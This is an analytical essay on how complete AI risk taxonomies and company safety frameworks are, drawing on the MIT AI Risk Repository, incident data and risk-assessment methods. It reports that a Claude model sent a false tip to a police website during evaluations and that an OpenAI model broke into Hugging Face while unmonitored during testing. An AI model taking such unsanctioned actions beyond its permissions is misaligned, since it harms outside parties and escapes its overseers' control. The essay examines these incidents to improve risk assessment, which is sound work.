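Leaving a risk off a list can be reasonable if the company explains why. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere was unusually direct in saying that it excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because studies of these dangers were methodologically immature. Its policy applies the evidence test, with the same bias towards risks that are easy to study.

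Several companies have revised their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, reports that a new Meta framework in April added loss of control to the company's earlier entries on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework covering cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice already names most of these added risks, so the additions show that companies can copy an outside list, but not that they are looking for risks on their own. The Index's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework the best grade, a B−, and xAI's a D. Those grades can't be compared with SaferAI's percentages, so we can't use them to tell whether any of the nine zeros has improved.

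### A list made from 74 lists

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, tried to combine existing lists of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint sites for documents that classify these risks. With citations and early suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. Software trained on the reviewers' choices ranked the records by likely relevance, and the reviewers stopped after 7,945, when it predicted that few relevant ones remained. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 people had recommended another 122 documents, of which the team kept 31.

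The March 2026 edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks. (In June the repository's site still listed 65 frameworks, apparently leaving out the nine that its *Repository Update* (2025) had announced in December.) There are fewer than 1,725 distinct risks, because a risk that appears in ten frameworks can have ten entries. To see how much the frameworks overlap, the researchers sorted the entries into 24 subjects, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

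The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subjects. The narrowest covers one and the broadest 20. More than three quarters of the documents discuss failures of AI systems, but only 7% discuss the risks of several AI systems interacting, even though companies now sell teams of agents. The first edition, in 2024, used a different measure but also showed gaps. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks that the others had identified.

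A developer that adopts one published framework will therefore probably miss most of the subjects that others have listed. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since the writer of a framework for chatbots may have no reason to discuss the electricity use of data centres. But the figure of 8 in 24 also overstates how complete the frameworks are, because it doesn't count risks that are missing from all 74 documents.

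Even the written lists are hard to find. The researchers who built the repository planned and registered their database search in advance, but it found only 21 of the first 43 documents. They found 13 more by following citations, and experts suggested the other nine. The researchers also excluded documents that were not in English or that dealt with only one industry or one kind of risk, so a hospital regulator's detailed list of diagnostic errors would not qualify.

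Experts recommended 44 documents before March 2025, and half qualified. Of the next 78, only nine did. People may be running out of new lists, or the later suggestions may have been less relevant. The last nine documents still added about 200 entries, roughly as many per document as the earlier ones. A better sign of completeness would be how often the researchers have to create a new subject for a new document. If the next 20 documents all fit within the existing 24 subjects, that would be some evidence that people have few new kinds of risk left to suggest, though there could still be kinds nobody has thought of.

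### Koessler and Schuett's warning

Before most of these frameworks existed, researchers had already warned that a list of risks can look complete when it isn't. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They strongly recommended taxonomies, which sort risks under headings, because an organisation without any structure will overlook things. But they cautioned that a taxonomy is rarely comprehensive and will "most likely miss some risks", and advised keeping at least two complementary taxonomies and revising them every few months. Ziosi and colleagues, citing this work, describe the danger as a "misleading sense of completeness". The nuclear industry's treatment of Class 9 accidents is an example.

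Later evidence suggests that people also give the risks on their lists the wrong weight. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers worry about with harms that have occurred. They took developers' concerns from 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, the short descriptions published alongside models on Hugging Face, and researchers' concerns from an earlier edition of the MIT repository, which had 967 entries. The harms came from 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news reports.

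| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' entries | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and offensive content (44%) and technical failures (37%), which together caused about half of the incidents. They gave much less attention to fraud, scams and manipulation, which made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues think this is because these harms depend on how people decide to use a model, which is difficult to predict from testing the model alone.

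When developers did mention misuse, they were often too vague to be useful. One listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a model that makes videos. That entry arguably covers the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, but readers can't tell from it how to prevent such scams.

These percentages measure what people emphasise rather than what they leave out, since a developer who devotes 4% of mentions to misuse has still listed it. The incident figures are also skewed towards events that make the news, which slow social changes seldom do, so the researchers' 18% for social and economic harm may reflect foresight. The model cards are weaker evidence about careful developers than their number suggests, because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others.

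### What the overlap between two teams would reveal

Engineers outside AI have long disagreed about which method finds the most hazards. The inventors of Leveson's method, which examines how each command in a system could cause harm, say it has found more causes of accidents than older techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that this is still disputed and that the method may find different causes rather than more of them. If so, a team that uses only one kind of method will miss causes the other would have found, and an organisation should use both. Koessler and Schuett give no figures for how much the results overlap.

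Such figures would be valuable because researchers can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many risks both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two teams study the same agent independently. The first lists 40 hazards and the second lists 30, with 20 appearing on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all hazards, its 30 imply a total of about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are still missing. If the lists shared only ten hazards, the same reasoning would give a total of about 120, and the teams would have missed about 60.

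This estimate is too low when the teams think alike. Two groups of engineers who have read the same papers will share many entries and blind spots, so their lists will overlap a good deal and look nearly complete. Published company frameworks are poor material for the same reason, because companies borrow from each other and from the EU's Code. The teams also have to describe hazards at the same level of generality for the count to be meaningful. A developer could still do this exercise with little effort before a release, preferably with one team from outside the industry, and a very small overlap would be a clear sign that the teams should keep looking.

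### Were recent harms on the lists?

Another approach is to start with harms that have happened and look for them in lists written beforehand. The table does this for four well-known cases.

| Harm | Earlier public lists | The developer's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides after long conversations with chatbots, from 2024 | Covered by broad headings, such as harm to a person's autonomy | No category for self-harm at OpenAI; Character Technologies was not among the twelve companies with frameworks |
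| Sexualised images of real people made with xAI's Grok, by January 2026 | Named specifically | Absent |
| A false tip that a Claude model sent to the police, July 2026 | Covered by broad headings, such as AI acting against human goals | Covered by "unsanctioned action", mainly for models in outside use |
| The break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model during testing, 2026 | Covered by cyberattacks and by AI acting against human goals | Covered by the cybersecurity entry, with a warning about models that get around their restrictions |

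Public lists included the harm in the suicide cases in general terms. By 2023, a widely used taxonomy from Google DeepMind researchers had a category for harm to "human autonomy and integrity". The MIT repository, which its team began compiling two months after Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024, now has headings on emotional dependence on AI and on content that encourages harmful acts, though neither heading mentions suicide.

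OpenAI's 2025 framework has no category for self-harm, as the Future of Life Institute comparison shows, so the framework's thresholds and required safeguards did not apply to it. OpenAI may still have considered self-harm, since companies often address it in other documents, such as rules for users. The previous framework tracked persuasion, which could be read generously to include a chatbot that encourages suicide. But both frameworks were about catastrophes, and the 2025 version sets the minimum at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

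The Grok images were the most predictable of the four harms. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett had mentioned that image generators already made "non-consensual deepfake pornography" possible, citing research from 2019. The EU's drafters put such images on their secondary list in March 2025. xAI's framework, published five months later, dealt mainly with malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it concentrated on events with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Sexualised images would not meet those criteria, however many people they hurt.

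The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

Anthropic's compliance framework of March 2026 lists the potential for "unsanctioned action" under sabotage and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute. That entry covers the false tip, but it would not have helped much. The framework applies mainly to models that outsiders use, and Anthropic was still developing the process for some internal uses. The entry also appears beside others about high-stakes sabotage, so a tester would have prepared for a model that undermines the company's research, not one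 that wastes a detective's time.

The Hugging Face break-in happened despite a suitable entry and a fairly specific warning, because OpenAI was not monitoring the model.

All four harms fitted a heading in an existing public list. Two of the developers had no suitable entry on their own lists, one had a broad entry with the wrong scope, and one had a good entry but failed to act on it. At least in these cases, the public lists were less of a problem than what each company took from them and did about it.

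However, this is poor evidence that the public lists are nearly complete. Journalists and victims report harms they can recognise, and harms that already have names are easier to recognise. An unnamed harm that builds up slowly might appear neither on a list nor in the news. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that incident databases rely on voluntary reports and so favour events that attract attention over the most likely or most severe ones.

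A matching entry is also easy to find after the event. For example, the repository's heading "lack of capability or robustness" would cover almost any malfunction. None of the four cases caused deaths on the scale that the frameworks were written for, so they are weak evidence of whether the lists cover the catastrophes that matter most.

A fairer test would start with someone dating a list and locking it before the harms occurred. A year later, a second person who had never seen the list would describe the incidents since then, and a third would decide which of them the list had covered, using a rule fixed at the start. A sensible rule would count an entry only if it was specific enough to suggest a precaution, so "sexual images of real people made without their consent" would count but "outputs realistic faces" would not.

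### Looking for what nobody has listed

The EU's Code asks signatories to run open-ended tests to discover "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Testers give the model a wide range of realistic tasks and watch what it does, instead of measuring one known danger. The evidence that such testing finds surprises is mostly examples, some of them striking. The cryptography findings, for instance, turned the general entry "cyber offence" into a specific hazard that engineers could start to fix.

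Realistic testing can also harm outsiders. The police received a false tip because a model under Anthropic's control could reach the real internet. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but its testers may now miss behaviour that appears only when a model deals with real websites.

Testers' successes don't show how much they overlook. One way to find out is to plant a flaw in a model and ask several teams to look for problems without telling them what the flaw is. If four in five teams find it, a developer has some reason to trust the method for flaws of that kind. But a planted flaw is probably easier to find than one nobody has imagined, so the test would probably overstate how well the method finds unimagined flaws.

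Incident reports are more useful for correcting a list's emphasis than for adding new entries. Without them, nobody would know that fraud deserves more attention than developers were giving it. They work best for harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to learn from, and help little with unprecedented disasters. Reports of near misses could help more, since a failed attempt can reveal a route to a harm that has not yet occurred. But somebody has to notice the attempt, and the delay over the police tip shows that a developer can be slow to notice what its own model has done.

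Outside experts supplied nine of the repository's first 43 documents and all 31 of the later ones. Asking them to brainstorm is less reliable than giving them a structure to work with. One useful structure is a grid. Google DeepMind researchers sorted accident scenarios by technical cause and by the path from that cause to a catastrophe, and found combinations that no published scenario covered. Similarly, Koessler and Schuett took an existing classification of global disasters, in which AI appeared only as a weapon, and combined its categories in new ways. They arrived at a scenario in which the food supply breaks down because people have come to trust automated systems completely.

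An empty square in a grid only suggests a risk to consider, and some squares are empty because the combination makes no sense. Koessler and Schuett say there is little evidence that scenarios produced by such exercises come true. A company would still have to judge whether each scenario was credible before spending much money on it. But checking a scenario costs little, and the people who build the models can help. Nvidia's framework describes interviewing its engineering teams to pick up early signs of risk, which any developer could copy within a week.

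The choice of experts matters as much as the method. Rao and colleagues note that their three sources leave out the views of users, affected communities and specialists in fields such as healthcare and finance. If a bank's fraud investigator had been asked in 2023 what criminals would do with a model that makes realistic videos, the investigator would probably have thought of the scams before any of the developers did.
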